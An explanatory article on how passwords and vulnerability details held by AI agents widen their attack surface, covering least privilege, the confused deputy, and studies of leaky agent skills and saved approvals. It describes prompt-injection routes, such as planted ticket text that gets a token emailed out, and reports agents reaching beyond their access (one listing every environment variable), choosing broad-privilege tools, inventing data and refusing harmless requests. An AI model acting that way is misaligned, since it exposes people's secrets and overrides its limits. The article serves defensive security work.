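# How credentials and vulnerability details held by an AI system widen its attack surface

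## Background: credentials, vulnerability details and attack surface

An AI system often holds more information than its task requires, such as passwords or notes on unfixed software flaws. Holding such information widens the system's attack surface, which is roughly the set of places where someone can attack it and the things they can reach from there.

Suppose a company uses a language model to summarise support tickets. Customers write in through a web form, and the assistant gives support staff a three-line summary of what each customer wants. During a trial, an engineer added the database administrator's password to the assistant's standing instructions so that it could look up order numbers. The company dropped the lookup after the trial, but nobody deleted the password. The assistant can also read the engineers' bug tracker, which runs on the same software as the tickets, and one entry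 describes an unfixed flaw in the company's login page.

An AI system does not need the password or the bug tracker to summarise a ticket. Both are *excess access*, meaning any information or ability a system has beyond what its current task requires.

Anyone who fills in the web form can put text in front of the assistant, so the form is a point of attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *attack surface* in its glossary as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Definitions vary, and one of those in *attack surface definitions* also counts the resources that each visible action increases or modifies. The wider sense suits AI systems better. In that sense, an *attack surface* is all the points at which an attacker can influence a system or take something from it, together with what each point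 leads to. A malicious ticket sent through the web form can produce a false summary when the assistant doesn't have the password, but the same ticket may lead to every record in the customer database when it does.

A *credential* is a password, key or access token that gives its holder the right to act on a system. NIST lists ten definitions of the term. The broadest is evidence of a right to authority, while most are narrower and concern the link between a person's identity and something that person possesses. An *access token* is a credential that a service issues to a program. (The full name avoids confusion with "token" in the sense of a unit of text that a language model reads.) The *scope* of a credential is the set of actions and data that it permits. The scope of a database administrator's password is usually everything in the database. *Vulnerability details* are information about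 where a software flaw lies or how someone can trigger it, such as an entry in a bug tracker.

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to carry out a task in several steps. The ticket assistant becomes an agent once it has a tool for querying the database. The *context* is all the text given to a model in a session: its instructions, any files and messages, and the output of its tools. In the example, the password, the bug report and an attacker's ticket can all be in the same context.

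### Why a language model is a poor place to keep a secret

A conventional program that logs in to a database typically reads the password from protected storage and passes it to one function. It handles what customers type into a form separately, unless the programmer has made a mistake. A language model receives its instructions, the customer's ticket, the password and tool output as one stream of text, and it generates its answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.

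This makes *prompt injection* possible. An attacker plants text in material that the model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, only to write a document that the system will read. An attacker could use any support ticket that a model reads in the same way.

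Engineers have dealt with systems that mix data and commands before. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a whistle could act as a command. The fault remained until AT&T redesigned its switches to carry commands on a separate channel. SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into an ordinary data field, has the same cause. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is the command, so the database never treats the rest as one.

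According to David C, language models have no equivalent fix. Training a model to prioritize its proper instructions, or marking off untrusted text, may make attacks harder, but the model still processes all of it as text to continue. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. Experiments are needed to measure how often attacks succeed.

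The same weakness affects secrecy. If a developer writes "never reveal this password" into the instructions, the model reads that sentence in the same stream as the attacker's text, which can override it. By contrast, when an operating system refuses to open a file, rewording the request doesn't change the result.

A secret in the context can also leak without an attacker. The model may repeat it in an answer. Some agents keep notes from one session for use in the next, and a password in those notes remains there after the task ends. David C advises developers to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs. This is sensible, but a developer who logs all of this will also copy any password in the context into the log store, where a different and perhaps larger group of people can read it.

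### Principles that predate language models

The ticket assistant breaks the principle of *least privilege*, which says that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. It is one of eight design principles for shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer ways for privileged programs to interact, and fewer programs for investigators to check when someone misuses a privilege.

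Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is that the designer should argue why something ought to be accessible and leave everything else closed. An engineer who wants the assistant to keep its password therefore has to show what the password is for, and nobody needs to prove that it is dangerous. They did not regard the principles as absolute, but took a violation as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

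They also compared information under a single protection to diamonds in a vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of the diamonds. The administrator's password works like that combination. The company gave it to the assistant so that the assistant could see order numbers, but the password also lets the assistant read customers' addresses and payment records, and delete all of this data.

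Saltzer and Schroeder cite the military rule of *need to know* as an example of least privilege. Under this rule, even people with a security clearance get a piece of information only if their duties require it. The reason, according to InformIT's *Design Principles for Security Mechanisms*, is that officials cannot communicate what they do not know. Similarly, a language model cannot disclose a password that is in neither its training data nor its context, except by guessing it.

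However, an agent that lacks the background to a task may do it badly. At Los Alamos during the Second World War, the people who ran the IBM calculating machines worked slowly at numbers that meant nothing to them. After the security staff let Richard Feynman explain what the calculations were for, the operators began to invent better methods themselves. A rule of giving an agent as little information as possible would therefore be too strict. The agent should get what its task needs, and the ticket summaries would be no worse without the password.

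A program can have authority without holding any secret. *Ambient authority* is access that a program has merely because of where it runs, without anyone having granted it for the specific action. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes it as authority that a user exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails. If an engineer starts an agent from her own terminal without further restrictions, it can open whatever her account can open.

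People with less authority than such a program can misuse its authority if it takes requests from them. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

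A *confused deputy* is a program with legitimate authority that someone with less authority tricks into misusing it. In Hardy's case, the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Tymshare's first repair let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's for each file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

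David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can fix a compiler so that it keeps its two authorities separate, but David C doubts that anyone can do the same for a model that reads untrusted text. He argues that designers should therefore assume prompt injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. He also repeats a rule from a discussion on X, that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, the assistant would have no access to the database while reading a stranger's ticket, because the stranger has none.

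### How a credential differs from vulnerability details

The two things the assistant holds but doesn't need are dangerous in different ways. Anyone who has a credential can use it immediately. OAuth is a standard that lets one program use another service with an access token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies a type called the bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use without showing that they also hold a cryptographic key. A plain password works the same way. A thief who copies one out of a ticket summary and can connect to the database needs no further skill.

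The issuer of a credential can cancel it by *revocation*, which makes it invalid, or by *rotation*, which replaces it with a new one. A stolen copy then stops working, although the thief keeps any data already taken. This happens only if someone suspects the theft or credentials are rotated routinely.

Vulnerability details are no use to an attacker until someone builds an attack from them. The entry in the bug tracker may state only that the login page mishandles a certain kind of input, and an attacker would still have to find out how to trigger the flaw reliably and what to gain by it. A report with a complete test case leaves much less of this work than a one-line title. Unlike with a password, nobody can revoke a leaked description. The company can perhaps switch off the affected feature for a while, but only a patch makes the information harmless, and only on machines that have installed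 it. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not fixed. A *one-day* is a flaw that is public knowledge while some machines still lack the patch. A flaw in common software can also do wider harm than a leak of the administrator's password, because it exposes everyone who runs the software rather than one company's database.

Saltzer and Schroeder offer a reason to treat credentials and vulnerability details differently, although they were writing about system design, not flaws. Their principle of open design holds that protection should depend on keys and passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Secrecy is therefore the proper defence for a credential but only a stopgap for a flaw, because someone else may find the same flaw by examining the software. They concede that not everyone accepts the principle,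 and that a secret design may make breaking in take more work and raise the risk of detection. Secrecy seems to help with flaws as well, since keeping the details of an unfixed flaw away from a system that has no use for them gives developers more time to patch it.

### Knowing a secret and using one unseen

A *credential broker* is a component outside the model that adds a credential to a request, so the model never sees the credential. For example, when the assistant looks up an order, the broker attaches the password, sends the query, and returns the order. A broker cannot hide vulnerability details in the same way, because an agent has to read what is wrong with the login page to repair it.

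Keeping a password out of the context prevents it from appearing in a summary or in the model's notes, but does not prevent misuse of the access the password grants. Hardy's compiler destroyed the billing records even though its authority came from an operating system licence that no user could copy. Similarly, planted text may cause the assistant to send harmful queries through the broker even if the text cannot extract the password. An agent may also misuse access without an attacker, by using whatever access it comes across to finish its task.

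Hiding the credential from the assistant still limits the harm. An attacker who has copied a password can use it for anything within its scope, from anywhere that can reach the system, until somebody revokes it, whereas one who can only steer the assistant has to work through its tools while it is running. What those tools can do depends on the credential's scope, and a broker that attaches an administrator's password to every query does not reduce that scope.

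Taking the password away from the ticket assistant would not stop anyone from planting text in a ticket, but it would limit what that text could achieve. The general claim about excess access is that each item a system holds without needing it gives an attacker something more to steal and another place to reach.

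## Working out what the system holds beyond its task

The ticket assistant example listed the two items the assistant did not need, but nobody gets such a list with a real system. Engineers add passwords during trials and then move to other teams, and because the assistant keeps working, nobody has a reason to check what it still holds. To remove excess access, a team first has to inventory what the system holds and compare it with what the task needs.

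The first step is to describe the system's task in a sentence or two that name the data it reads and the changes it makes. "Summarise each new support ticket in three lines" is specific enough, but "Help the support team" is too broad because someone could use it to justify almost any credential.

The inventory should record where each item is, what it opens, when it expires, who put it there, and which step of the task uses it. If nobody can name a step, the item counts as excess, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that designers must justify granting access rather than denying it. The inventory should name credentials without copying their values, or it becomes another file of passwords. It should also list vulnerability details and note how much each one reveals.

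### Where to look

The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can retain passages of the training text, including any passwords in it. Nobody can list these passages by inspecting the weights, but a company that trained the model further can record which tickets, documents or code it used. For a model bought from someone else, the company usually has to record the training data as "unknown".

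The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before every session. The tool definitions that accompany it describe what each tool does and what inputs it takes. Whoever makes the inventory should read both exactly as the model receives them, because software often assembles the prompt from several files, and one of those files may contain a key that nobody remembers. Coding agents also read instruction files that developers keep in the project folder. Radware's *The New .env* found that the credentials in such files were mostly Google API keys (access tokens for Google's services), but also included connection details for production databases with the passwords written inside. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation, so a search of the setup guide would have missed it.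 Radware sells security products, which is a reason for caution about several of the counts below.

Users can paste credentials and vulnerability details into their messages. An engineer who asks why a program can't connect to its database may paste the whole configuration, including the password, and a developer who wants help with a crash may paste a scanner's report on unfixed flaws. The text stays in the context for the session and in the transcript for as long as the company keeps transcripts. An inventory can't list what people will paste in the future, but a sample of old transcripts gives a fair idea.

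The next places to check are project files and environment variables. An environment variable is a named value that a program receives from the operating system when it starts, and developers often supply passwords this way to keep them out of their code. A program normally inherits the variables of whatever started it, so an agent launched from an engineer's terminal can receive every password stored in that terminal's variables. An operator can check this by starting a session under the agent's account, in the folder where it works, and listing the files it can read and the names of its variables. The list should include the hidden folders where command-line tools store their logins.

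Tool output is easy to overlook because nobody deliberately stores anything there. But whatever a tool prints usually goes into the context, and often into a log. Credentials may also end up in saved memory and settings, such as the agent's notes or a list of commands the user has approved. Large studies have counted credentials in both places, and their results appear below.

Access that an agent can use without holding a credential is the hardest to find, because a search for stored secrets won't reveal it. The agent may use a browser in which its user has already logged in, run on a server whose account can read the company's storage, or send requests through a credential broker. The inventory therefore has to list the actions the agent can take. For each system the agent can contact, someone tries a harmless read and checks what else the account permits.

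A list of what people deliberately gave an agent can leave out other information it can reach. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the sources that a user authorises for a task from those that the agent can reach. In its example, a user who wants to return a purchase gives the agent the item's name, the date of purchase and the reason for the return. The agent can also open the full order history and payment details through the logged-in account, although the user didn't provide them. An inventory of authorised sources would include only the three harmless facts and miss the rest of the account.

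*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers, which can be used to check the list for gaps. They run from the underlying model through memory and tools to other agents, third-party components and governance. Other agents belong on the list because an agent that can pass work to a second agent can in effect use the second one's credentials. Chu also argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another, so a clean scan of the code repository does not show that saved memory is clean. The layers come from one author's sorting of 116 papers and are more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

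### Debug output in agent skills

A *skill* is a package that gives an agent an extra ability. It contains a text file of plain-language instructions and usually some scripts that the agent can run. Many frameworks run skills directly on the user's computer, where the scripts can read environment variables and configuration files without separate permission for each one. This is another case of ambient authority, which the user grants by installing a skill that a stranger wrote.

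In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how often skill packages for AI agents expose credentials. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a February 2026 snapshot of 170,226 on the marketplace SkillsMP. They defined leakage as exposing a credential to any recipient or channel that the skill had neither declared nor required for its stated purpose.

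The team first searched the text and code for signs of credentials, such as the prefixes that providers put on their keys. For the code, they then checked whether a credential ended up in a risky operation, such as printing or a network request. This left 3,156 candidate skills, each of which they ran in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They supplied fake credentials, each with a unique marker, so that they could trace any copy that escaped. They ran every skill three times on an ordinary request and three times with a prompt injection planted in material it processed. Three authors then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

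The sample contained 520 skills confirmed as affected, about 3.1% of the total, with 1,708 separate issues. The problems came from carelessness in 437 of these skills and malice in the other 83. If the sample is representative, the whole marketplace had roughly 5,200 affected skills.

The careless skills accounted for 1,371 issues, and in 1,007 of them (73.5%, or 59% of all 1,708 issues) the skill exposed the credential in its output, mostly through debugging statements. For example, a developer whose script won't log in may add a line that prints the access token, to check whether it has arrived. This does little harm on the developer's own screen, but when an agent runs the script, the framework captures everything the script prints and adds it to the context, where an attacker could later request it through prompt injection. One skill for Google's office software printed both its access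 token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones.

Another 249 issues were credentials written directly into a skill's files, and 110 came from careless handling, such as passing a password as part of a command, where other programs on the machine may see it. The remaining five involved leftovers such as temporary files. In one, a skill for packaging Mac software wrote a private signing key into a folder that any program on the computer could read.

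The 3.1% could be too low or too high. The automated code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and did not follow a credential that a program copied from one variable to another, so the search probably missed some cases. But a single successful prompt injection in three attempts was enough to call a skill vulnerable, and 237 of the 437 careless skills were labeled that way because they leaked under attack but not consistently in ordinary use. Some of those leaks arguably reflect a weakness in the agent rather than the skill. The sample also comes from one marketplace, and Chen and colleagues concede that the rates on others may differ.

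Identifying 76.3% of the affected skills required reading the instructions and the code together. For example, the code may contain a function that forwards whatever it receives, and the instructions may tell the agent to give that function the user's password. Either part can look harmless on its own. Anyone making an inventory therefore has to read both for every installed skill, and run each skill once with a fake credential to see where the credential ends up.

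### Passwords in saved approvals

Claude Code asks its user's permission before it runs an unfamiliar command, and the user can allow the command once or permanently. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that when the user allows it permanently, Claude Code saves the exact text of the command in a settings file in the project folder. If the command contains a database password, the password is saved there in plain text.

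Apiiro, a company that sells application-security products, found 104,185 of these files publicly available in 103,617 GitHub repositories, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. The files contained 2,539 secrets spread over 1,994 repositories, a little under 2% of the repositories with such a file. The secrets included an administrator's cloud key belonging to a database company and the owner's password for a database of medical records.

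Developers commonly scan their code for secrets before they publish it, but the scanners mostly miss secrets in saved commands. A scanner such as Gitleaks or TruffleHog looks for the format of a key, either a prefix that a particular provider uses or a long random string. A person's database password may be an ordinary word, and in a saved command it follows an ordinary option, such as the one that specifies the password, so the scanner has no distinctive format to detect. Even when a scan finds nothing, someone has to open the settings file and read the approved commands. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, in agents' memory files and in notes written to hand work from one session to the next, so those need reading too.

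Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that nobody should put this file into a shared repository. Claude Code adds it to a list of files for Git, the program that tracks changes to code, to ignore, and Cherny concluded that people had created and published these copies by hand. Apiiro responded that the list is stored on one developer's computer and not in the project, so it doesn't protect a copy on another machine or a file that someone had already added. Its researchers also found that Claude had co-authored the change to the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories with real secrets, which casts some doubt on Cherny's conclusion. Cybernews does not explain how the 1,105 relate to the 1,994. Cherny said that the team was looking into ways to prevent the problem.

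Lakera, another security company, found the same settings file in packages on npm, a public registry from which developers download JavaScript packages. A package can include hidden files that its author forgot about. Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Thirty-three of those files, about one in 13, held live credentials.

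One in 13 is about four times the share that Apiiro found on GitHub. The two companies studied different populations and may have defined secrets differently, so averaging their figures would be a mistake. Both also profit when the problem looks large. Neither count shows how many unpublished settings files contain passwords. That is what matters for an inventory, because an agent or a thief with access to the computer can read a file even if it was never published.

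### Measuring the excess

Let *H* be the set of everything the system holds or can reach, and *R* the set of what its current task requires. The excess is *H* − *R*, everything in *H* that is not in *R*.

The definition works only if the members of the sets are fine-grained. Suppose the company brings back the order lookup, so that the ticket assistant needs to read the status of an order. The assistant has one credential, the administrator's password, and needs one, so counting credentials gives an excess of zero, which is wrong. Each member of *H* should instead be a permission, which specifies an action, the data it applies to and when it expires. The password then contributes permission to read, change and delete every table until someone changes the password, but the task requires only permission to read one table while the assistant handles a ticket.

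A system may hold more items than its task needs, items with a wider scope than it needs, or items that remain valid for longer than it needs. These excesses multiply, so a credential that works on 20 projects for 30 days, when the task needs one project for one day, gives 600 project-days of access instead of one. The shortest practical lifetime depends on the system that issues the credential, and a shorter lifetime does not help if a thief acts within minutes.

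Vulnerability details can be assessed in the same way as credentials, with some adjustment. The number of items is the number of reports. Scope is replaced by completeness, which is how much of each report the system holds. An agent that sorts bug reports by product, for example, may need the titles but not the test cases. The lifetime lasts until users have installed the patch.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer observed. A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions told the assistant to fetch an access token for GitLab, a service that stores and manages code, from a configuration file. The same file contained production passwords, an access token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

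The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to the outside company that ran the model. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it didn't stop but listed every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords. It then told the engineer that it had leaked secrets into the session and advised replacing them.

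*R* contains at most one item, the GitLab access token, and probably only the permission to read one project with it. *H* also contained the rest of the file, and after the tenth session it turned out to contain the environment variables too, which nobody had given the assistant on purpose. An inventory of what the assistant's account could read would have included all of these, not just the access token that an inventory based on the project's instructions would have listed.

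It would also have shown the engineer an easy fix, which was to put the GitLab access token in its own file and run the assistant under an account that could read nothing else. A credential broker would keep even that token out of the assistant's context.

### What the excess costs

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose that in each session there is a 0.5% chance that whatever the agent has read reaches someone who should not have it, and that a team runs 200 sessions. The chance that a given session passes safely is 0.995. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all 200 do is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, so the chance of at least one exposure is

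1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. Now say that losing the one credential the task needs would cost 1 unit, and losing the whole file that it sits in would cost 40. The expected loss is the chance of exposure times the cost. For the single credential that is about 0.6 units, and for the whole file about 25.

The 0.5% is a guess, and readers may well think it too high. Over 10 sessions instead of 200, the chance of an exposure falls to about 5%, and the expected losses fall to 0.05 for the single credential and 2 for the file. The file's expected loss is still 40 times the credential's, because the same probability multiplies both. People who disagree about how likely a leak is can therefore still agree on which of the two to hand over. The ratio depends only on how much harm losing each item would do, and on the assumption that an exposure reveals everything the agent has read.

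Independence is the weakest part of the calculation, because sessions share causes such as an instruction file, a habit or a misconfigured log. In an extreme case, one team in 200 has a set-up that leaks in every session, and the others never leak. The average rate is still 0.5% per session, but a given team's chance of any exposure is also 0.5%, however many sessions it runs. The formula gives 63% for 200 sessions. The affected team leaks in all 200 and can't tell from the average that it is the one leaking. NordLayer's case looks more like this. The same line in the project's instructions sent the assistant to the same file each time, and if sending the contents to an outside AI service counts as an exposure, the rate was 100% from the first session.

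The formula also counts the loss only once, but a team that replaces its credentials after the first exposure and changes nothing else will lose the new ones as well. Losses also don't simply add up, because a thief may use one password to find others, so 40 units may be too low for a file that holds credentials for several systems.

### Can anyone know in advance what an agent needs?

Summarizing a ticket is a narrow task, but much of the appeal of agents is that they can handle broad ones. A developer who asks an agent to find out why the website is slow can't say beforehand whether it will need the database, the server logs or the billing system. If the team withholds access to something the agent needs, it stops halfway and waits for a person, losing the time it was meant to save. On this view, *R* is unknowable, so it is sensible to give the agent broad access and let it choose what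 it needs.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents are valuable because they can carry out tasks flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users seldom list the actions that are off-limits, so a coding agent has to infer its limits from context.

Even for a known task, there may be no single smallest grant that suffices. Two permissions may both allow the request a task needs, while each also allows something the other doesn't. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) checked Google's and Microsoft's published permission tables. No single smallest grant existed for 3.2% of the Google tasks and 29.8–33.3% of those on Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach data in Microsoft's services. Rating permissions by level doesn't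 settle the choice, since Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which a service accepts requests) and one that reaches 11.

This makes *R* hard to compute exactly, but it is a weaker reason to grant broad access. When there are two candidates for the smallest grant, a permission that appears in neither is still excess. Reviewing a code change, for example, wouldn't plausibly require the password to the human resources system. The inventory can't always settle whether the last few permissions are needed, but those permissions would rarely cause a loss of 40 units.

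Researchers have tested the second half of the objection, that the agent will pick what it needs. In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) gave web agents 246 tasks, such as posting on a forum or commenting on code. Each task came with a chat, email or note that contained the necessary information along with irrelevant private details. In one example, the agent had to comment on a proposed code change after reading a conversation that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. The researchers counted a leak if an irrelevant detail appeared in anything the agent wrote. They then repeated the tasks with instructions that explained what counted as sensitive and gave worked examples.

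| Model | Tasks completed, before and after the instructions | Tasks with a leak, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5%, 41.5% | 36.2%, 8.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.1%, 32.1% | 45.9%, 17.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.0%, 42.3% | 25.2%, 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 33.3%, 29.7% | 11.8%, 7.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2%, 38.6% | 11.8%, 6.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0%, 30.9% | 9.8%, 6.5% |

The agents leaked information without any attacker involved, by using what was available to them. They did this most often when they had to write at length. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that called for a new forum post. The instructions reduced leaks in every model but also lowered task completion by 1.6 to 5.7 percentage points, mostly because agents began to refuse harmless requests. These models are now old, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about current ones.

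Newer models still seem to have this problem. Cheong and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. The user supplied a summary that lacked one field the form required. The missing value was in a place the agent could access but was not authorised to look in. The website also suggested that extra details would be helpful, but it contained no hidden instructions. The average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%, and the agents also disclosed other people's details, such as those of travelling companions.

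When the researchers told the agents to use only authorised sources and to leave other fields blank, the success rate fell to 30%, and the agents still disclosed something unauthorised in 77% of the tasks they completed. The form required one item that the user had left out of *R*, so an agent that obeyed could hardly succeed. The low success rate therefore follows partly from the design of the test, and it supports the objection less than it first appears to.

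The better comparison is with the runs in which the summary was complete. In the job application, most models had never succeeded when a field was missing from the summary, and three of them had invented an email address to fill it. With the field supplied, most succeeded nearly every time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 100% while disclosing almost nothing beyond what the form needed. Adding the field to the summary worked better than giving the models access to all the applicant's files.

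In the travel bookings, by contrast, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete, apparently because they no longer had a problem to solve and focused more on the website's suggestions. Supplying what the task needs is therefore not enough to prevent disclosure if the agent can still access other information. A check that removed unauthorised content just before the agent submitted the form eliminated over 96% of the disclosures without lowering the success rate further. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had poor results with a similar check, in which a model reviewed the agent's final output. One likely reason for the difference is that a form has a fixed list of required fields, whereas nobody can write such a list for a forum post.

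Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied how systems choose between levels of access, rather than how they handle personal details in a form. For *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, they built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools that could all do it. Three of the tools had narrow privileges and three had broad ones, such as administrator's rights or the ability to skip an approval step. Two models and then human reviewers checked the tools, and the researchers discarded scenarios in which a narrow tool could not do the task.

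They call an agent's choice of tool over-privileged if a tool with lower privilege would suffice and the agent has not yet ruled it out. Let *U* be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not ruled out, and *p*(*t*) the privilege of tool *t*. Choosing tool *h* is over-privileged if *U* contains a tool *l* with *p*(*l*) < *p*(*h*). In such a choice, the agent selects something from the excess, *H* − *R*.

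Six of the 11 models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of the scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while the better models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, stayed below 10%. But these better models used broad tools more often when narrow ones failed. The researchers made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, that had nothing to do with privilege. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only five scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

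This measure is arguably too strict. A person whose first two tools had failed might also use the administrator's account, but the test counts that as over-privileged because a third narrow tool remained untried. Still, connection errors happen every day, so an agent that falls back on broad access whenever the network is slow will use that access fairly often. NordLayer's assistant behaved in much the same way when its usual file was missing.

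Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered the rate of over-privileged choices from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model but raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% in another. Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped at first, but less after failures. Training models specifically to avoid over-privileged choices worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with almost no change in its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool use. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) also used training, and reports a smaller drop on Yang and colleagues' test, from 45.0% to 38.1%. It recommends such training as a complement to outside controls rather than a replacement. That seems right, because Qwen3-8B still used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than a quarter of the scenarios after training.

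An open-ended task is a poor reason to leave the choice of access to the agent. The agent can instead start with the access most of its tasks need and ask for more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes recent systems moving from fixed grants to narrowing access while the agent runs. A system can limit which tools the agent sees, allow a tool only when the current step requires it, and restrict which records the agent may name, how much of the result it receives, and how much authority it may pass to another agent. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) lists MiniScope among the systems that enforce limits outside the model. MiniScope derives a hierarchy of permissions and holds the agent to those of its task.

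A system that works out permissions from the wording of a request can misread an ambiguous one, and a manipulated request may ask for more than the user intended. Refusing something the task needed also takes up someone's time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes that researchers measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has not agreed on how to do so. *Permission Denied* (2026) offers one method for coding agents, which is to run the same tasks with and without limits on the network, files and privileges, and compare the success rates and costs. A company can do this with its own tasks to see how a restriction affects them before deciding whether to keep it.

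Records of past sessions also help to estimate *R* for an agent with varied work. If the agent has not used a credential in three months, there is little reason to keep it. But a list of what the agent used will overstate what it needed, because agents often use broad access when narrow access would have been enough. Someone still has to check whether each frequently used item could have been replaced by a smaller one.

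## How held information leaks or is stolen

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how information held by a system could reach an attacker through a chain of five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. (The tokens in the title are units of text.) Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes a vault for agents' credentials, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the chain is easy to check against an ordinary system.

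### One access token, five stages

Suppose the company with the ticket assistant brings back the order lookup. This time an engineer creates an access token for the order system and pastes it into the assistant's standing instructions.

| Stage | What happens | New copies of the access token |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The engineer pastes it into the instructions | The instruction file, plus any backups and later versions of it |
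| Propagation | The software sends the instructions to the model with every ticket and stores the session | The context, the conversation history, logs, saved memory, scripts the assistant writes, error messages |
| Trigger | A question, a planted ticket or an ordinary mistake leads the model to disclose or misuse it | The summary, email or comment that contains it, if the model discloses it |
| Execution | The thief, or the assistant itself, uses it to read or change orders | Usually none |
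| Persistence | The thief goes on using it from another computer | The thief's own copy, which works until someone revokes the access token |

Most of the copies are made during propagation, before any attack. If the assistant handles 200 tickets a day and the company logs the model's full input, the log store alone gains about 6,000 copies in a month. Deleting the access token from the instructions prevents new copies, but the old ones stay in systems built to store and search text. Error messages are a source of copies that is easy to miss. When a lookup fails, some programs print the whole request, including the credential, to help with debugging.

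A thief can also steal a stored copy of the information without going through the model. In June 2024, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets that customers had stored for Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and advised the affected customers to replace their credentials. The incident didn't involve a model revealing secrets. Kenney and colleagues note that the disclosure doesn't show that the intruder took or used every secret. They also cite earlier research on public GitHub repositories, where many credentials still worked long after someone had published them.

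### Three routes through the model

An attacker can ask the model for the secret. This requires that the attacker can talk to the model and that the secret is in its context or that the model memorised it in training. Customers in the ticket example never chat with the assistant, but a support worker, or anyone who broke into a support worker's account, could ask it to repeat its instructions.

Planted text can also make the model send the secret out. The attacker doesn't have to take part in the conversation but does need a way to receive the secret. For example, a customer might plant a request for an access token in a support ticket that an AI assistant summarizes. If the summaries stay inside the company, the token reaches the staff but not the customer. If the assistant also emails each customer an acknowledgement, it can send the token in that email.

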